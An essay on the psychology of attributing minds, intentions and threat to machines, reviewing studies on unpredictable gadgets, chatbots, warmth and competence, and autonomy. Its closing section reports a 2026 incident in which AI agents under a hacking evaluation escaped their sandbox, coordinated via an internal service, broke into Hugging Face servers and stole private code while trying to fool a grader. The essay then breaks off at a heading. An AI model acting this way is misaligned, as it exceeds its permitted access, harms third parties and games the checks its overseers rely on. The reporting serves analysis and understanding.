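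Psychologists call the need to understand, predict and control one's surroundings "effectance motivation". In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a car whose driver makes no inferences about it as long as it starts every morning. On the day it doesn't start, Epley says, "you give it a mind. You get angry at it." Unfamiliarity could lead to anthropomorphism in the same way. When a strange machine does something unexpected, the observer wants to know what it will do next, and human motives are the fullest set of explanations available. Heider later wrote that his film of moving shapes looked like chaos as long as one saw only movements, and became orderly once one saw motives.

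Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, suggested that people who need to predict a thing's behavior attend to its agency, while people who need company attend to its capacity for experience. On this view, someone puzzled by a machine would wonder what it was planning, and someone lonely would wonder whether it cared. Waytz and Young acknowledged that in earlier research the two kinds of attribution had mostly increased and decreased together.

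### Machines that misbehave

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, ran six studies to test whether the need to predict leads people to see intention. They first surveyed students about their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the machine seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). Among another 63, those with more frequent trouble were more inclined to say that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). But students who dislike computers might exaggerate both the malfunctions and the signs of a mind, so the team then ran experiments.

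In one study, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that resembles a furry animal. The predictable version of Clocky's description said the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze, while the unpredictable version said only that it would do one or the other. Each person read predictable descriptions of half the gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the rest, and rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The researchers asked them to take these questions literally. People gave the unpredictable gadgets higher scores even though they found them less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply more impressed by them.

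In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. The answers were random. For some visitors, half were "yes"; for others, eight out of ten were the same, either "yes" or "no". A further experiment kept the robot's behaviour the same and varied the observers' motivation. Its 63 participants watched clips of a robot, each of which stopped before the action ended. Some had to guess what came next and earned a dollar for each correct guess.

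| Experiment | People | Scale | Unpredictable machine, or paid to predict | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets | 32 | 1–7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Gadgets, in a brain scanner | 23 | 1–5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Asimo | 55 | 1–5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |
| Robot in clips | 63 | 1–7 | 2.20 | 1.65 |

Every difference is in the expected direction, though Asimo's random answers differed clearly only from the mostly "no" version. Most of the averages are near the bottom of the scale. Unpredictability moved people from thinking that a gadget had practically no mind to thinking that it had slightly more, which is far from believing that it means them harm. The experiment with payments is also less clear than it looks, because participants who had to predict the robot rated it somewhat higher on other qualities too, such as efficiency. They may just have become more interested in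 it.

Waytz and colleagues used brain scans to test whether people were speaking metaphorically when they said a gadget had a mind. When participants judged unpredictable gadgets, activity was higher in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that is active when people think about other people's minds. The researchers take this as a sign that such talk may be more than a figure of speech. But they note that the same region also responds to rewards and failed predictions, and a gadget that might do either of two things may make people think about prediction.

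The last study tested whether anthropomorphism satisfies the need that prompts it. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, thinking of two of them in human terms and the other two as a strict behaviourist would. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers didn't check whether their predictions were more accurate. Such confidence can mislead, as it did when Kasparov trusted his picture of Deep Blue enough to resign a position he could have drawn.

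### When something goes wrong

People are also more inclined to suspect that someone is behind an outcome when it is bad. Carey Morewedge, who worked on the gadget studies, tested this in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). Some participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. They were more likely to think their partner was a human rather than a computer after an unusually mean offer than after an unusually generous one, even when the human partners had no money at stake. In other experiments, people were more inclined to think another participant had influenced a gamble if they lost it than if they won, although they knew both results were equally likely.

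Being treated meanly in the ultimatum game made people doubt that they were dealing with a machine. Kasparov reacted similarly in 1997. He suspected human interference after a move that hurt him, but made no such accusation about the senseless rook move that helped him win the first game.

*Agency Attribution in Infancy* (Hamlin and Baron, 2014) reports a similar result in six-month-old babies, who treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one. Findings about babies need particular caution. Dozens of laboratories jointly retested a better-known result, that babies prefer a helpful character to an unhelpful one, and found no preference.

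*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful than when it was helpful. In the first, 78 people in a Manhattan park heard about a company chairman who is told that a new program will raise profits and also affect the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environmental effect, and starts the program. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In the second, 42 people heard about a lieutenant who ordered soldiers up a hill. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, and when it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done that intentionally.

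People also gave far more blame for the harm than praise for the help (4.8 against 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6). Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggests that the difference between blame and praise may explain the difference in judgements of intention.

The chairman in Knobe's study resembles the machines in many stories about AI, which harm people without caring whether they do. If an agent took processors that a hospital needed, Knobe's results suggest that many people would say it had harmed the patients on purpose, even if nothing in its calculations referred to them. This is an extrapolation, because the chairman is a person who has just been told about the harm. An AI system might have no representation of the harm, and people who knew that might judge it differently.

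### Why fluent language is a strong trigger

Gadgets and triangles have to move before people attribute minds to them, but a chatbot produces sentences, which until recently only people could do on any subject. Capraro (2026) suggests in *LLMorphism* that people therefore rely on a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language comes from a mind. This rule worked well when only people could produce such language.

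In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to arrange words to suit every situation. As Freire and colleagues recount, he allowed that a machine might utter particular words when prompted, but thought that no machine could adapt its words the way people do. Language models can now do much of what he thought impossible, so either they think or his sign isn't reliable.

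The habit may be very old. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke cites studies in which babies who can't yet talk treat communication as a sign of agency, often a stronger one than looking like a typical agent. Reinecke also mentions a popular evolutionary explanation for seeing too many agents. Mistaking the wind in the grass for a predator gave our ancestors a moment's fright, but the opposite mistake could get them eaten. This is plausible, but it better explains why people suspect that something is there than why they believe a chatbot has feelings.

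Freire and colleagues call the effect "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. People still see the face when they know it is only a cloud, and Freire and colleagues think people may still see intention in a chatbot when they know it is a program. ELIZA's users responded this way to much cruder text. Language also involves all three of Epley's factors, because it brings people to mind, offers an apparent explanation of what the system is doing, and provides company.

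Making a chatbot seem more human seems to have less effect than one might expect. A 2025 meta-analysis of experiments with text-based chatbots found that human-like cues had only a small positive effect on how socially people responded (described by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026, in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*). In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play the users and found that an assistant's social style hardly affected how much mind they attributed to it. Because the users were simulated and the results changed with the model, the study provides only limited evidence about actual users.

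### What people attribute to chatbots

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could have conscious experiences. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% allowed the possibility to some degree and 33% ruled it out. In the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), Colombatto said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". That claims more than the survey showed, because answers were on a scale from 1 to 100, and a person can give ChatGPT a low score without believing that it is conscious.

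What people say about AI can also differ from what they think. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that someone can say that ChatGPT is conscious without believing it, and that many people imply that it is conscious by saying, for example, that it cares. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they admit have none. A questionnaire can't easily show whether these users are using a convenient way of speaking or hold a belief that they would reject on reflection.

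In a survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a chatbot's self-reflection and emotional expression did more than its apparent knowledge to make a dialogue seem conscious. The same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases such as "I might be wrong" and references to a personal past can have this effect.

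How sentient people think an AI is also varies with the product they use. In the survey for *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, a companion app, rated its sentience at 5.43 on average, while ChatGPT users gave ChatGPT an average of 2.14. The app didn't necessarily cause the difference, because people looking for a friend may choose Replika because they are already inclined to see one in it.

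These studies are mostly about whether people attribute consciousness and feeling to chatbots, and hardly any examine whether people see them as ambitious. Evidence of the first isn't evidence of the second, because someone may think that a chatbot has feelings and is content to help. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish attributions of experience from attributions of intelligence, and in their experiment the two were related to trust in different ways.

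### How a chess program came to toy with its opponent

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A New York Times article the following year said that AlphaZero played intuitively, took risks, paralysed Stockfish and "toyed with it". Placani quotes the article as an example of hype.

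This description began with surprise. AlphaZero sometimes gave up pawns or pieces and got nothing back for many moves. Spectators, like Kasparov before them, expected chess programs to count material, so they could no longer predict what would happen next from what they knew about such programs.

People watching AlphaZero play chess would have wanted an explanation for individual moves, but they couldn't find one in its design. Stockfish's programmers had written rules for scoring a position, but AlphaZero's scores came from a neural network trained on millions of games, so nobody could point to the line of code that favoured a particular sacrifice.

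AlphaZero chose moves by their expected result, and it sacrificed pieces when it estimated that doing so would lead to a better result than its other moves. People already had an explanation for such sacrifices from human chess. Nineteenth-century masters sacrificed pieces for an attack, in a style chess writers call romantic. A person who plays like that is taking a risk, so it was natural to say that AlphaZero took risks too.

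The word "toyed" implies that AlphaZero had an attitude toward the loser. In some games Stockfish had hardly any useful moves left, and a person who kept an opponent in that state might be enjoying it. Morewedge's and Knobe's findings suggest that a bad outcome for one side would strengthen this impression, although neither studied spectators. AlphaZero may instead have had no reason to finish quickly, because its training rewarded a win equally however long it took. One could test the two explanations by collecting positions in which it had both a quick win and a slow one. A program that toyed with its opponents would keep choosing the slow win, while one that was indifferent to length would not consistently prefer it.

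The article also credited AlphaZero with insight, and that claim has held up better. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted patterns from its network and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. Surprise had led the article's author, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, to one claim about ability that was largely right and another about attitude that had no support. (He may have meant the second as a metaphor.)

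### How well the findings hold up

Knobe's result is better supported than Heider and Simmel's. *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973) supported Heider and Simmel's findings using rating scales, but with the same film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many researchers were still using that film 75 years after it was made, which is a narrow basis for a claim about people in general. However, Freire and colleagues cite later work in which other simple patterns of movement also gave an impression of purpose. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, tested Knobe's chairman story on thousands of people and found a similarly large difference.

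The evidence on unpredictable machines is more limited. The six studies by Waytz and colleagues agree, but they come from one team, and each group had between 23 and 63 people, most of them from universities. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson, people who couldn't control a set of moving marbles used more intentional language about them than people who could. But Waytz and colleagues point out that the first group may simply have had more to say.

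Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. This is the opposite of what should happen if people see minds in machines because they find them strange and hard to predict, since they should then do so less as they get used to them. Colombatto had expected such a decline, telling Imprint that frequent users would presumably come to see ChatGPT as a tool. Reinecke mentions another study in which reading actual ChatGPT transcripts increased anthropomorphism, particularly among frequent users of language models.

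This doesn't refute the theory. The link with frequent use comes from comparing different people at one time, and people may use ChatGPT more because they see a mind in it. Also, under the theory, anthropomorphism declines as people learn what a thing is like, and someone can read transcripts or chat with a model every day without learning how it works. But the results do make unfamiliarity a poor explanation for why people see minds in chatbots in particular. Regular users mostly know what to expect from ChatGPT, so its language and the company it offers are more likely causes. A better test would be to follow new users for a year and teach half of them how models are trained.

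Unfamiliarity explains even less about why people who build these systems see intention in them. Hubinger and MacDiarmid know far more about how models are trained than almost anyone else, and they still describe models as having aims. They may be mistaken, since uncertainty about what a model has learned could lead them to see intention in it, as students did with an unpredictable alarm clock.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

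Even if all these mechanisms work as described, it doesn't follow that machines have no aims. People who are too quick to hear predators in the grass are sometimes right, and the same mental habits lead us to see intentions in other people, who do have them. Freire and colleagues say that their account of linguistic pareidolia doesn't make every attribution of intention to an AI system mistaken.

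The psychology affects how much an impression of intention is worth as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers see intention in 95% of surprising machines that have an aim and in 80% of those that don't. If they initially gave a machine a 50% chance of having an aim, their impression should raise that only to about 54%. Suppose instead that someone moves the goal, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and the machine changes its route to reach it. If 90% of machines with that aim would do this but only 10% of others would, the probability rises from 50% to 90%.

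Successful prediction can also be evidence that a system has the mental states attributed to it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires works so well that beliefs and desires must really exist in their brains. If such explanations work as well for language models, that might be a reason to think the models have something similar. Like de Waal's argument about chimpanzees, this argument is weaker for a model that learned by imitating people, unless the explanation predicts behaviour that imitation wouldn't produce.

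## When a capable machine feels like a threat or a competitor

A person can see a mind in a machine without feeling threatened by it. Most dog owners credit their dogs with intentions, and in Cheng and colleagues' survey, people who described AI as more human mostly described it as friendlier too. Someone who feels that a machine is against us has also concluded that its goals conflict with ours. Psychologists have studied how people reach that conclusion about each other, and in their account ability plays a surprisingly small part.

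### Competent but cold

When a stranger comes up to you at night, you want to know whether he means you harm and whether he could do any. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argued in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002) that people judge groups in much the same way. In their stereotype content model, people rate a group on warmth (how friendly and trustworthy it seems) and competence (how capable it seems), and each combination of the two goes with an emotion.

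| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Pity | Admiration |
| Low warmth | Contempt | Envy |

Americans tend to see elderly people as warm but not very capable, and rich people as capable but cold. People who envy a group respect its ability but distrust how the group will use it.

In this model, groups with high status tend to look competent, and groups that people feel they are competing with tend to look cold. A patient can find a surgeon both brilliant and kind because surgeons have high status and don't compete with their patients. On this account, a machine's growing ability shouldn't make people see it as an enemy unless they also think they are competing with it.

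Researchers have tested the model in several countries, including Germany, Norway and India. According to *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, people rate most groups high on either warmth or competence and low on the other. Competition is less reliably linked to coldness than status is to competence. *Social–Structural Antecedents Come Forward to Elicit Envy to Distant Out-Groups* found no link between warmth and its measure of competition, possibly because the questions covered threats to a culture but not jobs or resources.

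In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) applied the model to AI across nine studies with 3,300 participants. They first checked that people see AI systems as more than tools. Thirty people gave virtual assistants, recommendation systems and game-playing programs higher ratings for having intentions, goals and a mind of their own than they gave everyday tools with similar uses. In a later study, 154 people rated real systems on scales from 1 to 5.

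| Kind of system | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 3.68 | 3.11 |
| Game-playing programs | 3.65 | 2.66 |
| Recommendation systems | 3.27 | 2.70 |

The assistants and the game-playing programs scored almost the same for competence, so perceived ability can't explain why the assistants seemed warmer. A more likely reason is that an assistant's job is to help its user, while a chess program's job is to beat its opponent. But the game-playing programs' warmth score of 2.66 is only a little below the middle of the scale, so they didn't seem very cold. Recommendation systems have no opponent but seemed almost as cold, perhaps because people suspect they serve the company that runs them.

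McKee and colleagues then varied the descriptions of invented systems. In one experiment, some of the 901 participants read about a game-playing system "designed to find it rewarding to help a partner win games", and others read about one that found it rewarding to beat its opponents. Across all the systems described, participants rated those rewarded for helping people as sharing human interests slightly more (3.31 against 3.15), and participants who saw more shared interests also saw more warmth. In another experiment, 903 people read about a system that either acted on its own initiative or waited for a prompt. They rated the self-starting systems as more autonomous, and those who saw more autonomy also saw more competence, so impressions of a machine's ability can depend partly on whether it waits for a prompt.

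In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with an AI partner for small sums of money. Each player received ten tokens and chose how many to give away, and every token given became five for the other player. Each player ended up with 50 if both gave everything and 10 if both gave nothing, but a player who gave nothing while the partner gave everything got 60 and left the partner with none. McKee and colleagues had trained three versions of the AI, whose rewards depended to different degrees on how well the human did, and they explained this to the participants. At the start, participants rated the version whose rewards depended most on the human's result 3.08 for warmth, and the version whose rewards depended least on it 2.26. People who rated their partner as warmer gave it more tokens in the first round, but their ratings of its competence made no detectable difference.

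The participants who saw the selfish version as cold were right, at least within the game. They knew how its rewards worked, and the differences in perceived warmth were larger after they had played two rounds with it. So distrust of a machine isn't always prejudice, and it is most justified when people know what the machine's training rewarded.

### Jobs, safety and being special

Research on conflict between human groups distinguishes two kinds of threat. Realistic threats endanger jobs, resources or physical safety. Identity threats, also called symbolic threats, endanger whatever makes a group feel distinctive. A robot that can run a warehouse is a realistic threat to the people who work there. A program that writes a moving poem may be an identity threat even to people who don't earn money from poetry.

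Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested whether superior ability is enough to make robots seem threatening. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with a robot. Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android that has skin, hair and clothes and closely resembles its engineer. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. Half of the viewers were told that the new robots could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems, and the other half were told that the robots could do these things better than humans. The viewers then rated how threatening robots in general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

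| Robot interviewed | What the film claimed | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Better than humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| NAO | Better than humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| NAO | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 |

Hearing that robots outperform humans made people feel more threatened only if the robot looked almost human. With NAO, a machine-like robot, the claim made no significant difference, and people felt slightly less threatened on average. The researchers had expected ability alone to matter. They suggest that people may see a capable but machine-like robot as a useful device under human control. But they used only one robot of each kind, and an android may disturb people for reasons other than its resemblance to a rival. Everyone also heard that the robots were fairly capable, so the experiment compared capable robots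 with very capable ones.

*Can we control it?* (2017), by three members of the same team, found a clearer effect of autonomy. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck had Americans watch robots carrying out various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Viewers who were told the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They were also more negative about robots and more opposed to robotics research.

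That description combined autonomy with disobedience. A satnav that finds a new route without asking is mildly autonomous, and drivers are usually grateful for it, but they would be alarmed if it ignored their destination. The viewers may have felt threatened mainly by the disobedience, and calling a machine disobedient is already close to saying that it is against us.

People also have mixed feelings about autonomy. In *Robocalypse?*, 163 German students read about a robot called VIVA that had either a lot of autonomy or a little. Those who read about the more autonomous version felt more torn about it, although they didn't report more conflicting thoughts and feelings.

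A German survey comes closer to separating autonomy from ability. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, asked 891 people about AI in medicine, hiring and lending. In medicine, people saw little threat in a program that recognised a disease, predicted its course or recommended a treatment, but they were more worried about one that decided on the treatment by itself. Deciding takes no more medical skill than recommending, since both require picking the best treatment, but it removes the doctor who could overrule the program.

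The respondents were also generally less worried about AI in medicine than about AI that screens applicants for jobs or loans. This fits the stereotype content model, because a patient and a hospital usually want the same result, while an applicant wants a loan that the bank may want to refuse.

### People who redraw the line

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford noticed that when AlphaGo was beating the world's best players, people talking about it often turned to what AI still couldn't do. They suspected that people were protecting their sense of being special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the two researchers drew up a list of twenty human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do, such as using logic and language, remembering, and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love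 and having desires. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division, as respondents thought humans were better than AI at all twenty, but by a much wider margin for the distinctive ones.

Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rate how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. People did not lower their ratings of logic and language, though the researchers had expected them to because machines now had these abilities. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers call the result the "AI effect".

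This looks like a response to an identity threat, though people might also emphasise love and humour just because an article about machines brings the contrast with humans to mind. Either way, it doesn't show that they saw AI as hostile, since people can feel diminished by a machine without thinking it is trying to diminish anyone. "Having desires" was among the attributes they considered distinctively human, so many of these readers probably thought AI was very capable but had no desires.

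Machines that seem emotional may lower our opinion of other people instead of uniting us against the machines. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who see a humanlike mind in a machine with social and emotional skills come to see actual employees as somewhat less human, and may treat them worse. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that no human could have, because people then saw a contrast between machines and humans.

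### A machine that likes the breeze

In most of these studies, the more autonomous machine might also have seemed smarter or more likely to have feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated autonomy from feeling while keeping the machine's work the same. In four experiments with 2,702 Americans, they described an invented assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems, finds information and writes summaries, and varied what else people learned about it.

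They first ran three pilot studies with 374 people to find out what autonomy and sentience mean to the public. Participants associated autonomy with independence, choice and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. They linked free will to both, so the two ideas overlap for many people even though philosophers define them separately.

In the first experiment, 254 people read about a version of Corion with or without autonomy. The version without autonomy can't turn itself on, so when a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, it stays off until somebody needs a calculation. The autonomous version turns itself on when the breeze arrives, abandons its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. Everyone then read about a workday when Corion's boss told it that it was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime.

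Pauketat and colleagues report the effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Autonomy strongly increased how much mind people saw in Corion (*d* = 1.47). It only slightly increased their ratings of the harm AI might do (*d* = 0.28), by about half a point on a seven-point scale. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would see more mind in Corion than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 85% of the time, but would expect more harm from AI only about 58% of the time. Autonomy made no clear difference to support for banning advanced AI (*d* = 0.12).

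The effect may have been so small because the questions about harm concerned robots and AI in general, and people can learn little about those from one imaginary assistant that likes reading about wind. The story about overtime could have pushed the effect in the other direction, since it gives Corion a grievance that only the autonomous version seems able to act on.

The second experiment, with 256 people, instead varied what Corion felt. One Corion felt nothing when the breeze came, and the other felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time. Readers of the second version saw much more mind in it (*d* = 2.14), expected slightly more harm from AI (0.32) and favoured bans slightly more (0.30). They also thought this Corion was far more autonomous (1.64), although the text described only its senses and feelings. The autonomy they read into it may therefore have worried them.

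To check this, Pauketat and colleagues varied both autonomy and sentience. In the third experiment, 741 people read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth repeated this with 1,451 people but left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they had clashed with people's existing understanding of them.

| Experiment | Effect of autonomy on expected harm | Effect of feeling on expected harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of feeling on support for bans |
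|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Not tested | None | Not tested |
| 2 | Not tested | Higher | Not tested | Higher |
| 3 | Higher | None | None | Lower |
| 4 | Higher | None | None | None |

Autonomy slightly increased expected harm in every test. The published statistics imply a *d* of about 0.24 in the third experiment and 0.11 in the fourth, where the effect was only just significant. Feeling had no effect on expected harm once the text also specified whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had also appeared between the second experiment and the third, so the change might reflect what people had read in the news. The effect of feeling on support for bans reversed and then disappeared, so it is probably best ignored.

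In the pooled results of all four experiments, feeling had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70). Those averages cover all seven outcomes, including whether people noticed that the autonomous Corion was autonomous, so they are very weak evidence about fear. Autonomy affected how dangerous AI seemed more consistently than feeling did, though feeling had the larger effect on how much mind people saw.

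Autonomy also made people more inclined to say that AI deserves respect and fair treatment. A description that makes a machine seem more dangerous can evidently also make it seem to deserve better treatment, though people don't usually think about enemies this way.

None of these experiments varied ability, autonomy and feeling together, so nobody can rank the three precisely. But superior ability had no clear effect unless the robot looked human, and neither did feeling once people knew how autonomous the machine was. Autonomy is the best supported source of threat, though its effect was small in the most careful experiments.

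Few people seem to see much of a mind in real AI systems. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 things, including 14 AI systems, animals, a rock and a corporation. Participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than the rock. Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and betray them, scored highest among the AI systems for the ability to plan and control itself, but only about as high as a chicken. If the public's widespread concern about AI depended on seeing an ambitious mind in it, these scores would probably be higher.

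### Does the fear come first?

Most of these studies measured perceived threat, which is a judgement. An insurer can judge that a river threatens a town without being afraid of the river. Someone might decide that a machine has hostile aims and become frightened as a result. This is just as plausible as the common assumption that fear or awe comes first and leads people to imagine a motive.

Psychological theory mostly supports the view that people judge something to be a threat before they fear it. In the stereotype content model, people first judge a group's warmth and competence, and the emotion follows. Kieslich and colleagues likewise argue that fear arises when people see a threat and doubt that they can cope with it. In their example, a person whose loan application goes to an AI system works out what a refusal would mean and may then become afraid of that, rather than of the computer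 itself. Their survey found that people who saw more threat also reported more fear. But each person answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so the survey can't show which came first, and frightened people might also be quicker to see threats.

There is some experimental evidence for the first order, though it doesn't concern AI. Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham showed people awe-inspiring scenes from the BBC series *Planet Earth*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*, they wanted to know whether awe could make people sense a supernatural presence, since most people would assume the reverse. *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* reports that it could. Awe also made people more likely to see human intention in random events, apparently because it left them less able to tolerate uncertainty. This resembles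 the need to predict and control things, which Epley and colleagues' theory treats as a cause of much anthropomorphism.

A move like AlphaGo's 37th may well inspire awe, and awe may lead spectators to see a purpose behind the move, though the second step appears to be untested. Even if awe has this effect, something else would have to make the purpose seem hostile, since people awed by a landscape don't think it is competing with them. Fear might do that, but when Hou and colleagues had people read about the dangers of AI, the readers didn't clearly start describing AI in more human terms.

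Złotowski and colleagues found that perceived threat statistically accounted for part of the link between robots' autonomy and opposition to robotics research. But they varied only the robots' autonomy and measured both perceived threat and opposition, so they couldn't establish which came first. People who disliked the autonomous robots might have called them threatening to justify their dislike.

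Experiments could help settle whether fear makes people see ambition in AI or whether seeing ambition makes them afraid. In one, researchers could frighten half of the participants with something unrelated to AI, show everyone the same recording of a system solving a hard problem, and ask what the system wants. If fear has this effect, the frightened half should see more ambition. In a second experiment, researchers could vary what people learn about the system's goals and then measure their fear. Both effects might be real, in which case fear and suspicion could reinforce each other.

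Envy is harder to study because people usually envy someone for having something, and it isn't obvious what a program has. McKee and colleagues left emotional responses to later research, but suggested that an AI system might get its status from its developers. If so, some of what looks like envy of the machine could be envy of the company that owns it.

### Who is competing for the job

Workers have better grounds than most people for feeling that they are in competition with AI. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees about whether they worried that AI would add to their tasks, reduce their control over their work, devalue their skills or lower their standing. All of these worries make sense even if the AI has no desires. Senior staff were less worried about losing control. Employees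 who thought that AI was adding to their tasks used it more often and had used it for longer, possibly because they were the ones who had been given it. Several of the researchers work for technology companies, and a single survey can't show what caused what.

Suppose a translation agency pays a freelance translator £60 per document. It then switches to a language model that costs £1 per document and pays her £20 to correct the output. For each document, she loses £40 and the agency gains £39, or its clients gain if competition forces it to lower its prices, but the model gains nothing. If the translator used the same model herself and kept her £60 fee, she could do more work in a day and would be glad the model was capable. Her fee might soon fall because other translators can buy the model too, but then she would be competing with them rather than with the model.

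Workers have often understood that their dispute over machines is with their employers. In 1811 and 1812, framework knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed stocking frames, often choosing those of masters who had cut their pay and sparing the rest. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike against the studios for 148 days, partly over AI. They won a contract that lets writers use AI if the company agrees but forbids the company to make them use it.

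How people respond depends partly on whom they think they are in conflict with. A translator who sees the AI model as her rival may hope that it is bad at languages. If she sees that her dispute is with the agency, she can bargain over fees, notice and who benefits from the time saved. Based on the stereotype content model, she may well come to see the AI model as capable and cold. That impression would reflect how the agency used the AI model, and would not be evidence of the AI model's aims.

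## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about aims

How an AI system responds to an obstacle helps show what it is aiming at. In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally produced a great deal of this evidence when agents it was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Investigators have since read the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote while working. People who know this record still disagree about whether it shows ambition, loyalty, diligence or a badly run test.

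### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent received a program with a known weakness and instructions to obtain a secret code using only that weakness. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to know the limits of their ability. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other.

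Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% can't be done in the intended way. Perhaps the two figures differ because models found some of the recorded answers in unintended ways, or because the estimate is too high.

Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other notes in an internal service that supplied them with software, and it became a message board. Agents also reached the internet through the service, found exposed login details there, and used them to break into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI noticed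 suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

The best account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed a program would check the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked so that they could fool it.

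OpenAI wasn't using any such program. The agents could have got perfect marks by handing in the codes they already had.

### How many agents took part

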